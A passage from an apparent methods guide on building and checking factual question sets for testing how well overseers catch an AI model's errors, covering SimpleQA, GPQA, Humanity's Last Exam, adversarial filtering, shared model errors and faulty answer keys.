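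As they wrote each question, the annotators marked four replies from OpenAI models as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They could continue only if at least one was incorrect. For most of the project the replies came from several versions of GPT-4, but near the end GPT-3.5 replaced one of them to make some questions easier. Once the questions were written, the team used ChatGPT to check for missing units, answers that could change and questions with several answers, and sent any problems back to the annotators.

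A second annotator answered each question without seeing the first answer. This person also judged whether the question had one indisputable answer and whether that answer would stay the same. The team kept a question only if the two answers matched, the second annotator approved it on both counts, and the annotators' sources came from at least two different websites.

Finally, a third annotator answered a random sample of 1,000 questions. An *autograder*, a model that compares an answer with the answer key, marked 56 of the third annotator's answers wrong. Wei and colleagues read all 56:

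| Reason for the mismatch | Questions |
|---|---|
| The autograder rejected a correct answer | 15 |
| The third annotator gave an incomplete answer | 7 |
| The third annotator contradicted the source they cited | 6 |
| The question or its answer key had a real fault | 28 |

SimpleQA's creators estimate that about 3% of its questions are faulty. One asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Another asked when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve, but two reputable websites gave different dates. A third asked what year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at an exhibition, but it was shown there in both 2014 and 2015.

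As with machine-written questions, faulty questions can make up a larger share of the answering model's apparent errors than of the whole set. At a rate of 3%, about 120 of the 4,326 questions would be faulty. GPT-4o got 60.8% of the set wrong, or about 2,630 questions, so faulty questions could make up at most 5% of its errors. For a newer model that got 20% wrong, they could make up as much as 14%.

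The true rate may also be higher. The third annotator could reveal a fault only by giving a different answer, and all three may have read the same mistaken page. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions. Requiring two websites helps, but many sites copy from Wikipedia. Haas and colleagues later looked for conflicting sources and removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%. They had already selected those questions partly for difficulty, which makes faults more common, so the 12% is not directly comparable with the earlier estimate.

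### What SimpleQA's rules reward

The requirement that at least one of four replies be wrong is fairly mild. If a model gets a question wrong one time in five, and its replies are independent, at least one of four will be wrong 59% of the time. Many questions that GPT-4 usually answered correctly could therefore enter the set. This makes SimpleQA easier than it would be if every reply had to be wrong, but it also makes sound questions more likely to be included.

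SimpleQA's question writers had to start again whenever all four model replies were right, which gave them an incentive to reuse any type of question that had worked. Once a writer found that GPT-4 did not know when one Colombian municipality was founded, asking about another was an obvious next step. This could explain why SimpleQA has 119 questions of that kind, but confirming it would require a record of who wrote them. An experimenter can easily discourage repetition by limiting how many questions each writer may submit on one type of fact or from one website.

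The annotators who wrote the questions also judged whether a model's replies were wrong. An annotator who wanted to finish a question could mark a correct reply as incorrect because it was worded differently, and the second annotator's work would not reveal this. The question might then be sound but too easy. Having someone else grade the replies would remove the temptation.

Scores are easy to misread when questions were chosen because models fail them. The Decoder (2024), a technology news site, corrected its article on SimpleQA after its writer had taken the low scores as a sign of the models' overall ability. An overseer who checks GPT-4o's answers to SimpleQA questions will see errors far more often than an ordinary user would. The questions were hard for more than OpenAI's models, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 28.9% correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o.

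### Humanity's Last Exam: prizes for questions that models fail

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, invited specialists around the world to contribute questions to *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE). Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions took part (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025). Contributors had to submit an answer and a detailed explanation with each question, along with their name and affiliation. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. A non-expert overseer would struggle to judge whether a model's answer was correct.

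The organizers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Co-authorship was probably the bigger draw for most contributors, because the prizes covered only 550 questions and the public set alone has 2,500.

A question first had to be too hard for a group of leading models. Every model had to fail an exact-answer question, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. The group included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, with two more models for questions without images. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

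Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored the questions in their own fields from 0 to 5 and suggested improvements, with one to three reviews per question. In a second round, the organizers and a group of particularly thorough reviewers chose the best questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, shows that about 6,000 candidates remained before the final selection. The organizers published 2,500 and kept others private.

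### What a contributor could gain from a bad question

Accepting only questions that models fail favors bad questions as well as difficult ones, because a wrong answer key or vague wording can make good answers look like failures. An honest contributor who keeps revising a question until every model fails may stop at the revision that made it ambiguous.

HLE's numbers show how strong this effect could be. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer key and all of these passed the model check, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers, or 27%. The 5% is an assumption, and some attempts may have been revisions of the same question, but any check that rejects most sound questions will increase the share of faulty ones.

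Reviewers had to reject anything subjective or easy to find online, ask for an explanation of unusual jargon, and check that the models' answers were actually wrong, because the automatic comparison sometimes failed to recognize a correct answer. The second round had a separate score for trick questions, which included basic questions that models happened to get wrong and artificially difficult ones, such as a long calculation that would be simple with a calculator. Such questions would be poor tests of oversight, because a person with ordinary tools could catch the error without knowing anything about the subject.

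The review process was less effective at catching wrong answers. Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes, and told them it was fine to lack the background. Reviewers also saw the contributor's explanation, so nobody had to reach the answer independently before the question entered the set. A well-written question with a mistake deep in its solution could pass both rounds. After later audits and corrections, the organizers estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers.

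The prizes and co-authorship encouraged different behaviour. The organizers picked the winning questions for quality, so a contributor hoping for $5,000 had a reason to spend time on one excellent question. Co-authorship required only one accepted question, so people also had a reason to submit many and hope one got through. The first audit found that imprecise questions often came from contributors with low acceptance rates, which suggests that some people did this. Limiting each person's submissions, with a higher limit for those who have a larger share accepted, would discourage careless submissions without discouraging good writers.

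HLE did not have non-experts try the questions, so it provides much less evidence about the knowledge gap than GPQA does. The organizers looked for questions that were easy to look up by comparing models' answers with and without search, then had people examine the questions that models got right only with search. This removes some of the easily searched questions, but it does not show how well a patient person with a browser would do. Mathematics also makes up 41% of HLE, so an experimenter interested in factual errors could use only part of it.

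### Private sets that laboratories write for themselves

AI companies also write factual questions for internal use, such as Anthropic's 100Q-Hard. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the company's report on its tests of the model), describes 100Q-Hard as a set of difficult questions written by people. The models answer without search, and a grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The main result is a net score like the one for AA-Omniscience.

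Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model hallucinates (invents facts) much less than Sonnet 4.6. Outsiders don't have the 100Q-Hard questions, so they can't rerun the test to check a claim like this. They also can't estimate how many answers in the key are wrong or how difficult the set would be for a human overseer.

Artificial Analysis (2025) published 600 of the AA-Omniscience questions, with the same mix of topics as the full set, and kept the rest private. Other researchers can check the public questions for faults, which gives them some idea of the quality of the private ones.

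Most experimenters can produce a small private set of questions, but it will give imprecise estimates. If a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong and the overseer catches 24 of those errors, the detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 61% to 92%. That could distinguish a good overseer from a very poor one, but usually not two reasonable methods of oversight from each other.

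### Cost, yield and time

The three projects report different parts of their costs. The figures per question below are calculated from the numbers above.

| | GPQA | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers before acceptance | Two experts and three non-experts | One other annotator | Nobody is required to |
| Known payments | Bonuses based on validators' answers | Not reported | $500,000 in prizes, or $200 per public question |
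| Yield | 448 of 546 questions in the main set, 198 in Diamond | 4,326 questions from an unreported number of drafts | 2,500 public questions from over 70,000 attempts |
| Reported time | Over 30 minutes per non-expert, or more than 90 minutes per question | Not reported | 3–5 minutes per review |

HLE's $200 per question excludes the reviewers' work, the organizers' time and the cost of running the models. If each of the 13,000 submissions received one to three reviews of three to five minutes, the first round of review alone took between 650 and 3,250 hours. Contributors who never won a prize also supplied a great deal of unpaid expertise. A less prominent project might find it hard to attract such contributors, since part of their reward was co-authorship of a widely read paper.

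GPQA's non-expert stage must have taken more than 670 hours for the 448 questions. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, that is at least $75 per question, before paying the writer or either expert. Diamond questions are more expensive because nearly two-thirds of the full set of 546 did not qualify. The non-experts' time on all 546 comes to more than four hours, or about $207, for each of the 198 questions in Diamond.

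SimpleQA's procedure was almost certainly the cheapest per question, since finding a date on a web page takes much less time than working on a graduate-level chemistry problem. It is a sensible procedure to copy for tests of factual recall in which overseers cannot search. Collecting a third independent answer for every question, rather than only for a sample, would catch many of the remaining faults at a modest cost.

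GPQA's non-expert stage is worth paying for if overseers have web access, but not necessarily for every question. An experimenter could first have experts confirm the answers and then run the answering model. If the model gets 60 of 200 questions wrong, three non-experts could attempt those 60 and a random 60 of the questions it got right. At 30 minutes per attempt, this would take 180 hours, compared with 300 for all 200 questions. The non-experts should not later serve as overseers in the same test, because they will already have spent half an hour researching each question.

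## Making the questions hard for the right party

Difficulty means something different for each party in a test of oversight. A question is hard for the answering model if the model often gets it wrong, hard for the overseer if they can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, and hard for the experimenter if the true answer is difficult to establish. An ideal question is hard for the answering model, moderately hard for the overseer and easy for the experimenter.

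| Type of question | Example | Answering model | Overseer without search | Experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure | On which US television station did the Canadian series *To Serve and Protect* debut? (KVOS-TV) | Hard | Hard | Easy with a good source |
| Multi-step | How many years after its power station opened did Halvern switch off its last gas street lamp? (two) | Hard, because any step can fail | Moderate, if the answer shows its steps | Moderate, because every step needs a source |
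| Ambiguous | Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet? (Chicago, or the law firm Sidley & Austin) | Often looks harder than it is | Hard, because the overseer has to guess the intended reading | Hard |
| Trick | How many times does the letter "r" appear in "strawberry"? (three) | Hard for many models of 2024 | Easy | Easy |

The television and Obama examples come from Wei and colleagues, who used the Obama question to show annotators what to avoid.

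Errors add up quickly in multi-step questions. If a model gets each of three facts right 80% of the time, it gets all three right only 51% of the time. An overseer who knows just one of the facts may still be able to catch the error.

Some trick questions are hard for people too. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) has 254 questions for which a web search returns conflicting or unhelpful results, and about 11 of them contain a false premise. Without search, none of the four models tested, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, answered any of these false-premise questions correctly. An overseer could easily miss the false premise too, as with the imaginary ban on gas lamps in Halvern.

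Pham and colleagues also had five researchers attempt 50 of the questions, with up to 15 minutes of Google searching for each. They then gave the researchers five links per question, one to a page with the right answer and four to misleading pages. An experimenter can use the same two stages to find out why overseers struggle. Overseers who do much better with the links mainly had trouble finding the right page, while those who don't can't recognize the right answer when they see it.

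### Choosing a filter

*Adversarial filtering* means keeping only the questions that chosen models fail, as FACTS Parametric did with five open models. The experimenter has to decide which models to use, how many of them must fail and how often, and whether they can search.

Requiring more models to fail a question sharply reduces the number of questions left. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, tested four models from different companies on 2,200 machine-generated questions and kept the 1,013 that at most half of the models answered correctly. All four models failed only 147 of them. *ARCH-B* describes those 147 as potentially difficult, ambiguous or invalid, and people reviewed all 1,013 by hand. As with Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a strict filter raises the share of faulty questions, which makes this review more important.

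Using a varied group of models makes the result depend less on the gaps in any one model's knowledge. *ProactiveBench* (2026) describes a filter with 22 models from 10 families, ranging from half a billion to more than a trillion parameters. Few experimenters need that many, but five models from one company would probably share many of the same gaps.

The filtering models should have search if the answering model will have it. In the SealQA experiments, built-in search raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 254 questions from 15.0% to 20.5%, but adding Google results to DeepSeek-R1's prompt lowered its accuracy from 22.4% to 11.0%. So search may not help a model with a question it fails from memory, and may make it fail one it would otherwise answer correctly.

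### Testing the failures again

A model can fail an easy question by chance. Suppose the answering model has a 90% chance of getting each of 500 questions right and a 10% chance on each of another 500. The table shows what happens if the experimenter keeps only the questions the model fails and then asks it those questions again.

| Filter | Questions kept | Correct on the retest | Accuracy on the retest |
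|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| Failed once | 500 | 90 | 18% |
| Failed four times out of four | 328 | 33 | 10% |

With either filter, the model scores 0% on the attempts used to select the questions. Filtering on a single failure leaves 500 questions, 50 of which are easy ones that the model happened to miss. Those 50 produce half of the correct answers on the retest. Requiring four failures removes almost all of the easy questions, so retest accuracy falls to the model's true rate on the hard ones.

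The same thing happened with HLE, where GPT-4o later answered 2.7% of the final set correctly and o1 answered 8.0%, although both had been among the filtering models. Phan and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the models' answers and chose to leave the questions in. They warn against reading much into small changes in scores near zero. For SEAL-0, the hardest part of SealQA, Pham and colleagues kept only 111 questions that five models had failed across 10 to 15 attempts. Four of those models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, scored zero when evaluated on the set.

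Repeated attempts help only if the model's answers can vary. At temperature zero, a model always picks its most likely next word, so four attempts may produce nearly the same answer. The experimenter should use the settings that ordinary users get, or reword the question between attempts.

Asking a model the same question several times also shows how consistent its errors are. Wei and colleagues asked models each SimpleQA question 100 times and found that the answers a model repeated most often were more likely to be right. If a model gives 1931, 1928 and 1936 as the year of Halvern's last gas lamp, an overseer who can ask again will soon become suspicious. If it wrongly answers 1931 every time, the overseer gets no such warning, so consistent errors are probably harder to catch. Recording which errors are consistent would let testers check this by comparing detection rates.

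Once the experimenter has chosen the questions, they should discard the answers used for filtering and collect new ones for the overseer to judge. The new answers give an unbiased estimate of the model's error rate. They also include some right answers, which the experimenter needs to measure false alarms. If the experimenter drops more questions after seeing the new answers, the estimate becomes biased again and they need another set of answers.

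### Bias against the filtering models

Filtering with one model makes a test especially hard for that model and models related to it. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this with 18 language models and four datasets. In two of the datasets, the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The other two were multiple-choice tests of common sense.

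Phang and colleagues used a procedure called AFLite. The filtering model first converts each question into a list of numbers. AFLite then trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, removes the questions that most of them get right, and repeats this until few easy questions remain. Phang and colleagues ran AFLite with each of the 18 models in turn as the filtering model and tested all the models on each resulting set.

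Stronger filtering models generally produced questions that were harder for all the tested models. On one dataset, most models scored 80–90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model had filtered it. Random guessing would score about 33%. The models' ranking also changed depending on which model did the filtering, partly because scores this close can change order by chance. When the filtering model and the tested model shared a pretrained base, the tested model almost always fell in the ranking, usually by several places, and never rose.

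Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and advise against measuring a dataset's difficulty with the model that filtered it. They suggest that filtering with several models together might reduce the bias. Their models were small by current standards and trained for each task, so the effect could be larger or smaller with today's chatbots.

SealQA shows a similar pattern in newer models. Without search, GPT-4.1 answered 15.0% of all 254 questions correctly and o3-mini answered 12.6%. On the 111 questions in SEAL-0, GPT-4.1 scored zero and o3-mini scored 3.6%. GPT-4.1 was one of the filtering models and o3-mini was not, so the change in ranking is expected. But o3-mini's score represents only four correct answers, too few to measure the size of the effect.

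The more recent *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese benchmark for medical safety, addresses the opposite concern, that filtering may have given related models an advantage. It compares 15 models from the five families used in filtering with three general-purpose models from other families. The scores measure how safely models handle medical conversations, so they can't show whether filtering for factual errors puts related models at a disadvantage.

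An experimenter testing oversight may want to filter questions with the answering model itself, since the aim is to find questions that this model gets wrong. That works as long as they test the model again by having it generate fresh answers, and don't use the result to rank it against other models. The bias is a bigger problem when the overseer is related to the filtering model. Such an overseer probably lacks many of the same facts, so its detection rate will be lower than on a more typical set of errors. An overseer from another family may know the facts and catch the same errors easily. Testing both would show how much the detection rate depends on the choice of overseer.

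### Comparing a strong model with a weak one

A question that every model fails may be hard or broken. If a strong model answers it correctly and a weak one doesn't, the question is much more likely to be sound.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter of this kind for the web-search questions the company used to train Beam, its first model with openly available weights. The company kept a question if a strong model's solve rate was at least 12.5 percentage points higher than a weak model's, or if the weak model never solved it. It says that when a weak model does better than a strong one, the expected answer is often plausible but incorrect. It also removed maths and science questions on which the strong model did worse than the weak one.

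Reflection AI also had a model attempt each question several times and collected any alternative answers that came up repeatedly. A model then compared these with the expected answer. The company dropped the question if the model chose the alternative, if both answers met the question's conditions, or if neither did.

Other checks dealt with questions that were difficult for irrelevant reasons. For example, some search questions depended on pages that the company's search tool couldn't open. For science questions adapted from online forums, a model reviewed several graded attempts to find out why they had failed:

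- If several attempts agreed with one another but not with the expected answer, the expected answer was probably wrong.
- If a rejected answer was defensible under another reading, the question was ambiguous.
- If equivalent answers received different grades, the grader was unreliable.

Only the remaining failures counted as real difficulty. An experimenter could use the same diagnosis to separate questions that are hard for the answering model from those that only seem hard.

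A strong-against-weak filter suits a test of oversight. The answering model can act as the weak model, and the strong model can be a more capable model or the same model with search. Suppose the answer key lists 1934 for Halvern's last gas lamp, and the answering model gives that year in one of eight attempts while the strong model gives it in seven. The overseer will then have plenty of errors to catch, and the strong model's agreement gives the experimenter some reason to trust the key.

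A gap of 12.5 points is small for this purpose, because with eight attempts per model it is only one extra correct answer. If both models had a true solve rate of 50%, the strong one would meet this requirement by luck on about 40% of questions. Requiring a gap of 50 points, or four extra correct answers, would reduce that to about 4%. The smaller gap may be adequate for Reflection AI, which needed very many training tasks and kept removing bad ones during training. An oversight test has far fewer questions, so each bad one matters more.

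The rule that the weak model must never solve a question lets in questions that the strong model never solves either, including some with wrong answer keys. Human reviewers should check those questions before they are used in an oversight test.

With more than two models, an experimenter can check whether the models that answer a question correctly also tend to score higher overall. ATLAS, a testing method described in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), removes questions when the correlation between a correct answer and a model's total score is below 0.10. This filters out questions that stronger models are no more likely to answer correctly than weaker ones.

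### Errors that models share

Filters based on a gap between models tend to remove questions on which both models make the same error. Suppose both learned from the same website that Halvern switched off its last gas lamp in 1931, which is wrong. If they make this mistake equally often, there is no gap and the filter removes the question. If neither ever gives the right year, Reflection AI's solve-rate rule would keep the question, but the check for alternative answers might remove it because 1931 comes up so often.

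Removing such questions makes sense in training, where a wrong answer key rewards the wrong behaviour. But in a test with a model as overseer, it removes the errors that the overseer is most likely to miss. Suppose the answering model makes 60 errors and the strong model makes 20 of the same errors. An overseer similar to the strong model catches 36 of the other 40 but only 4 of the shared ones. Its detection rate is 67% on all the errors, but it would be 90% on the filtered test, which excludes the shared ones.

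Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (c<sub>obs</sub> − c<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − c<sub>exp</sub>)

Here c<sub>obs</sub> is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over all questions, and c<sub>exp</sub> is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. Two independent models that are each 70% accurate on questions with four options would both be right 49% of the time and choose the same wrong option 3% of the time, so c<sub>exp</sub> is 0.52. If the two models actually agree 76% of the time, κ is 0.5. A κ of zero means that they agree no more often than independent models would.

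Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge 39 other models' answers to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions. The judges saw no answer key and had to rely on their own knowledge, much like the overseer in a factual test. They accepted more answers from models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84, partly because the more similar models were also more accurate. With accuracy controlled for, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

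In one case, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%. Choosing an overseer from another company may not solve the problem, because the judges also favoured similar models from outside their own family.

A judge can accept more answers by missing errors or by raising fewer false alarms. The main measure combines the two, so the results don't show exactly how many errors the judges missed. Goel and colleagues also measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and they note that a correlation doesn't prove that similarity caused the judges' leniency.

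A study of 130 models found a related trend, in which more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Question difficulty did not seem to explain much of this similarity. If the trend has continued since early 2025, shared errors are now a larger part of what a model overseer has to catch.

An experimenter should therefore keep the questions that both the strong and weak models fail, have people verify the answers, and report the overseer's detection rate on them separately. Many of these questions will be faulty at first, so each usable one will take more human work. Human overseers may not find these errors unusually hard to catch, unless they learned the same mistakes from the same sources as the models.

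### Keeping harder questions in reserve

Questions become easier for answering models as the models improve. Before SEAL-0 was released, o3 had the highest score on it, at 14.4%. GPT-5 later reached 43.2%, and both models used search. Pham and colleagues caution that GPT-5 may have seen the questions in training or found them online, so some of the gain may not reflect greater ability. In early 2025, when the best score in their table was 13.4%, HLE's creators thought models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of the year. A model using tools had passed 50% by April 2026.

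*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) gives a formal account of this decline, in which questions distinguish best between leading models when their difficulty is close to those models' ability. Easier questions contribute less as models improve. In a test of oversight, this means that models make fewer errors on the questions, which may still be as hard as ever for a human overseer.

An experimenter can prepare for this by recording how often several models answer each question correctly and estimating its difficulty. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* uses a standard formula from educational testing:

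probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − β)</sup>)

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty on the same scale. Suppose 200 questions match the current model's ability, so it gets about 100 wrong. A later model with an ability two units higher would get only about 24 of them wrong. A reserve of 200 questions that are two units harder would give the later model about 100 errors. The formula assumes that the same questions are hard for all models. Phang and colleagues' results show this is only roughly true, so the experimenter should test the new model before relying on the estimate.

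A reserve needs questions of widely varying difficulty. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* compares 15 filters, including some that keep questions with average success rates from 5% to 95% and others that keep only those between 40% and 60%. Some of the narrow filters left too few questions for the difficulty estimates to outperform a simple baseline. Keeping most sound questions and sorting them by difficulty is therefore better than discarding those that are currently too hard.

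Experimenters should have people check the answers to the hardest questions when they create the reserve, while the writers and their sources are still available. When they start using the reserve, they should include some of the old questions. If the overseer does worse on the new questions but as well as before on the old ones, the questions have become harder for the overseer. People who resemble the overseers should also attempt a sample of the reserve without help, to check that the knowledge gap has not become too wide.

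## Checking that the answer key is right

Every way of collecting questions leaves some wrong answers in the key. As earlier examples showed, the questions with wrong answers in the key make up a larger share of the answering model's apparent errors than of the whole question set. A short formula gives the size of this effect.

### How wrong keys collect among the errors

Let *e* be the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key, and let *a* be the answering model's true accuracy. Assume for now that the model never gives the same wrong answer as the key. It then disagrees with the key on every question that has a wrong key, and on a share 1 − *a* of the others:

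share of disagreements that have a wrong key = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

Suppose 3% of 1,000 questions have a wrong key and the model is 90% accurate. The model's answers disagree with all 30 wrong keys, and the model makes 97 real errors on the other 970 questions. Wrong keys therefore cause 30 of the 127 apparent errors, or 24%.

A perfect overseer would seem to do badly on this test. On the 30 questions with a wrong key, the model gives the true answer 27 times. The overseer rightly accepts those answers, but the experimenter records them as misses. The other three answers match neither the key nor the truth, and the overseer rejects them along with the 97 errors on correctly keyed questions. It therefore appears to catch 100 of 127 errors, a detection rate of 79%.

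The problem gets worse as models improve. This table keeps the share of wrong keys at 3%:

| Model's accuracy | Apparent errors in 1,000 questions | Share with a wrong key | Recorded detection rate of a perfect overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 418 | 7% | 96% |
| 80% | 224 | 13% | 89% |
| 90% | 127 | 24% | 79% |
| 97% | 59 | 51% | 51% |

A key that was good enough for one generation of models can thus be useless for the next. Keeping wrong keys below 5% of the apparent errors requires an *e* of about a twentieth of the model's error rate, or about five wrong keys in 1,000 questions for a model that is 90% accurate.

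In practice, a model sometimes repeats the key's mistake. If it repeats ten of the 30, the apparent errors fall to 117, but ten wrong answers now count as right. A perfect overseer rejects them, so it appears to have a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The effect is small, but these ten mistakes are hard to find because checking the model's apparent errors won't reveal them.

### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

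FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, tested its tools on the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and noticed mistakes in the answer key. In July 2025 it reported that 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of the text-only questions in those subjects had answers that conflicted directly with peer-reviewed papers.

*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse screened 321 questions with an agent called Crow and consulted independent specialists. The literature contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set called HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

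FutureHouse's examples show how different the faults can be:

- One question asks how long a single-dose ampoule stays usable after someone punctures it in a sterile environment. The key says one hour. FutureHouse and an outside expert read the US pharmacy standard as giving that limit for vials only, so staff would have to use an ampoule immediately.
- Another asks what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been recorded eating. The key says nectar, but FutureHouse found no good source for this.
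- A third asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The key says oganesson, an element of which scientists have made only five atoms. Predictions suggest that it would be a solid, and published estimates of the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

The ampoule answer is wrong if FutureHouse has read the standard correctly. The snakefly answer lacks support, but an obscure paper could confirm it. The oganesson question is too loosely worded to have a reliable answer.

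Phan and colleagues, who organized HLE, replied in a revision of their paper. They had already audited two samples of 300 questions, using reviewers from leading US research universities and letting each question's writer respond. The 15.4% disagreement rate for the whole public set came from this audit. They then separately reviewed a biology, chemistry and health subset and found a rate of about 18%. The rate would have been 25% if they had counted every question to which at least one expert objected, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method.

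Phan and colleagues defend the lower figure by saying that a reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. Some questions also draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily look up. Some multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible option. This could excuse the snakefly question, because five of its seven options (all but nectar and fungus) involve plants or insects with names specific to New Zealand, where no snakeflies live.

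Counting single objections exaggerates the problem. If each of three reviewers wrongly objects to 5% of sound answers, 14% of those answers will get at least one objection. But a question's writer has a reason to defend it, and reviewers may give in to someone who knows the subject better. The true rate of wrong keys could therefore be above or below 18%.

Either of these error rates is high enough to distort a test of oversight. If a model answers 60% of the questions correctly, wrong keys would account for 35% of its apparent errors at the 18% rate and about half at the 29% rate. Whichever rate is right, the answers in this part of HLE should be checked before anyone uses it to test overseers.

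### What HLE-Verified changed

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 public HLE questions in two stages. They work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those they later tested.

In the first stage, outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its explanation separately. Several leading models also made eight attempts at each question, and in-house experts weighed the results. A question passed only if the experts considered both its wording and its answer to be sound. This left 668 questions that needed no changes.

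The second stage dealt with questions that seemed repairable. Two teams of specialists independently proposed corrections, models suggested others, and in-house experts chose or combined them. The experts could not change what a question was testing. They repaired 1,143 questions this way and labelled the remaining 689 as uncertain, noting why and what kind of specialist could settle each one.

Zhai and colleagues sorted the faults into 19 categories. Five are faults in the question, such as missing information or a false premise, and ten are in the explanation. The other four are in the answer, which can be incorrect, incomplete, too vague to check or badly formatted. Incorrect answers were the most common of these four in every subject they repaired, at roughly 70% to 97%.

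These numbers don't mean that three-quarters of HLE is faulty. The repaired questions include some where only the explanation was wrong, which doesn't affect scores, and many of the uncertain questions may be sound. The change in models' scores is a better measure of the damage. On average, accuracy rose by 7 to 10 percentage points over the whole set, and by 30 to 40 points on questions where the wording or answer had been faulty.

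GPT-5.2, for example, rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on the faulty questions and from 33.4% to 43.3% on the full text-only set, so about 15% of its apparent errors disappeared. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the faulty ones make up about 26% of the set. The same calculation for the six other models in the main comparison gives between 24% and 29%. These estimates are well above the organizers' 15.4%, partly because they include repairs to notation that may not have changed the answer.

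Some of the corrections are open to dispute. One question is about a way to speed up a language model, in which a second model drafts words and the main model accepts or rejects them. Test-takers must give the share of drafts the main model will accept if the two models are identical. The original answer was less than 100%, because computer chips can round the same calculation slightly differently. The corrected answer is exactly 100%, which is right in theory. Someone who had run such a system could reasonably defend the original answer, so an experimenter would do better to drop the question or specify that it is about the theory.

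### Comparing ways to check an answer

Each way of checking an answer misses certain faults:

| Check | Good at finding | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A second person answers without seeing the key | Slips and vague wording | Mistakes in a source that both people used |
| Compare several sources | Conflicting dates and figures | Mistakes that one site copied from another |
| Ask a panel of specialists | Faulty reasoning and misused terms | Facts known only to the question's writer |
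| Inspect questions that models appear to fail | Many wrong keys at low cost | Wrong answers that the models share with the key |
| Inspect a random sample | How common wrong keys are overall | Most of the individual faults |

For SimpleQA, a second annotator answered every question independently, and Haas and colleagues later compared sources when they cut the set down to SimpleQA Verified. Their final manual check still found dates more or less precise than the question asked, and reference links that were dead or irrelevant. Having a second person answer each question independently is therefore a good first check, but someone also has to open the sources.

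The most efficient check is to inspect the questions that models appear to get wrong, because wrong keys are concentrated there. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* to build *platinum benchmarks*, which are clean enough for a reliable model to score 100%. They gave questions from 15 older datasets to several leading models, and people inspected every question on which at least one model was marked wrong. They corrected the answer if only the key was wrong and removed the question if it was badly worded.

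As in Reflection AI's checks, a wrong key was the likely problem when the models agreed on a different answer, while disagreement among the models suggested that the question was badly written. Vendrow and colleagues removed 53 of 600 questions from SVAMP and GSM8K, two sets of school maths problems, and corrected the answers to four others. One corrected question says that you had 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags you had, but the key gave the answer as two.

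Reading datasets were worse. Vendrow and colleagues checked 750 questions from three of them, removed 193 and corrected 16. One question was "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" A worker who needed an unanswerable question had changed "is" to "isn't" in an existing one.

In most of the 15 datasets, faulty questions and answer keys explained more than half of the models' apparent failures, but some errors were real. For example, most models failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen until "it got full of ink", because they interpreted "it" as the pen. An experimenter who dismissed the last few errors on an old dataset as noise would have missed real errors like this one.

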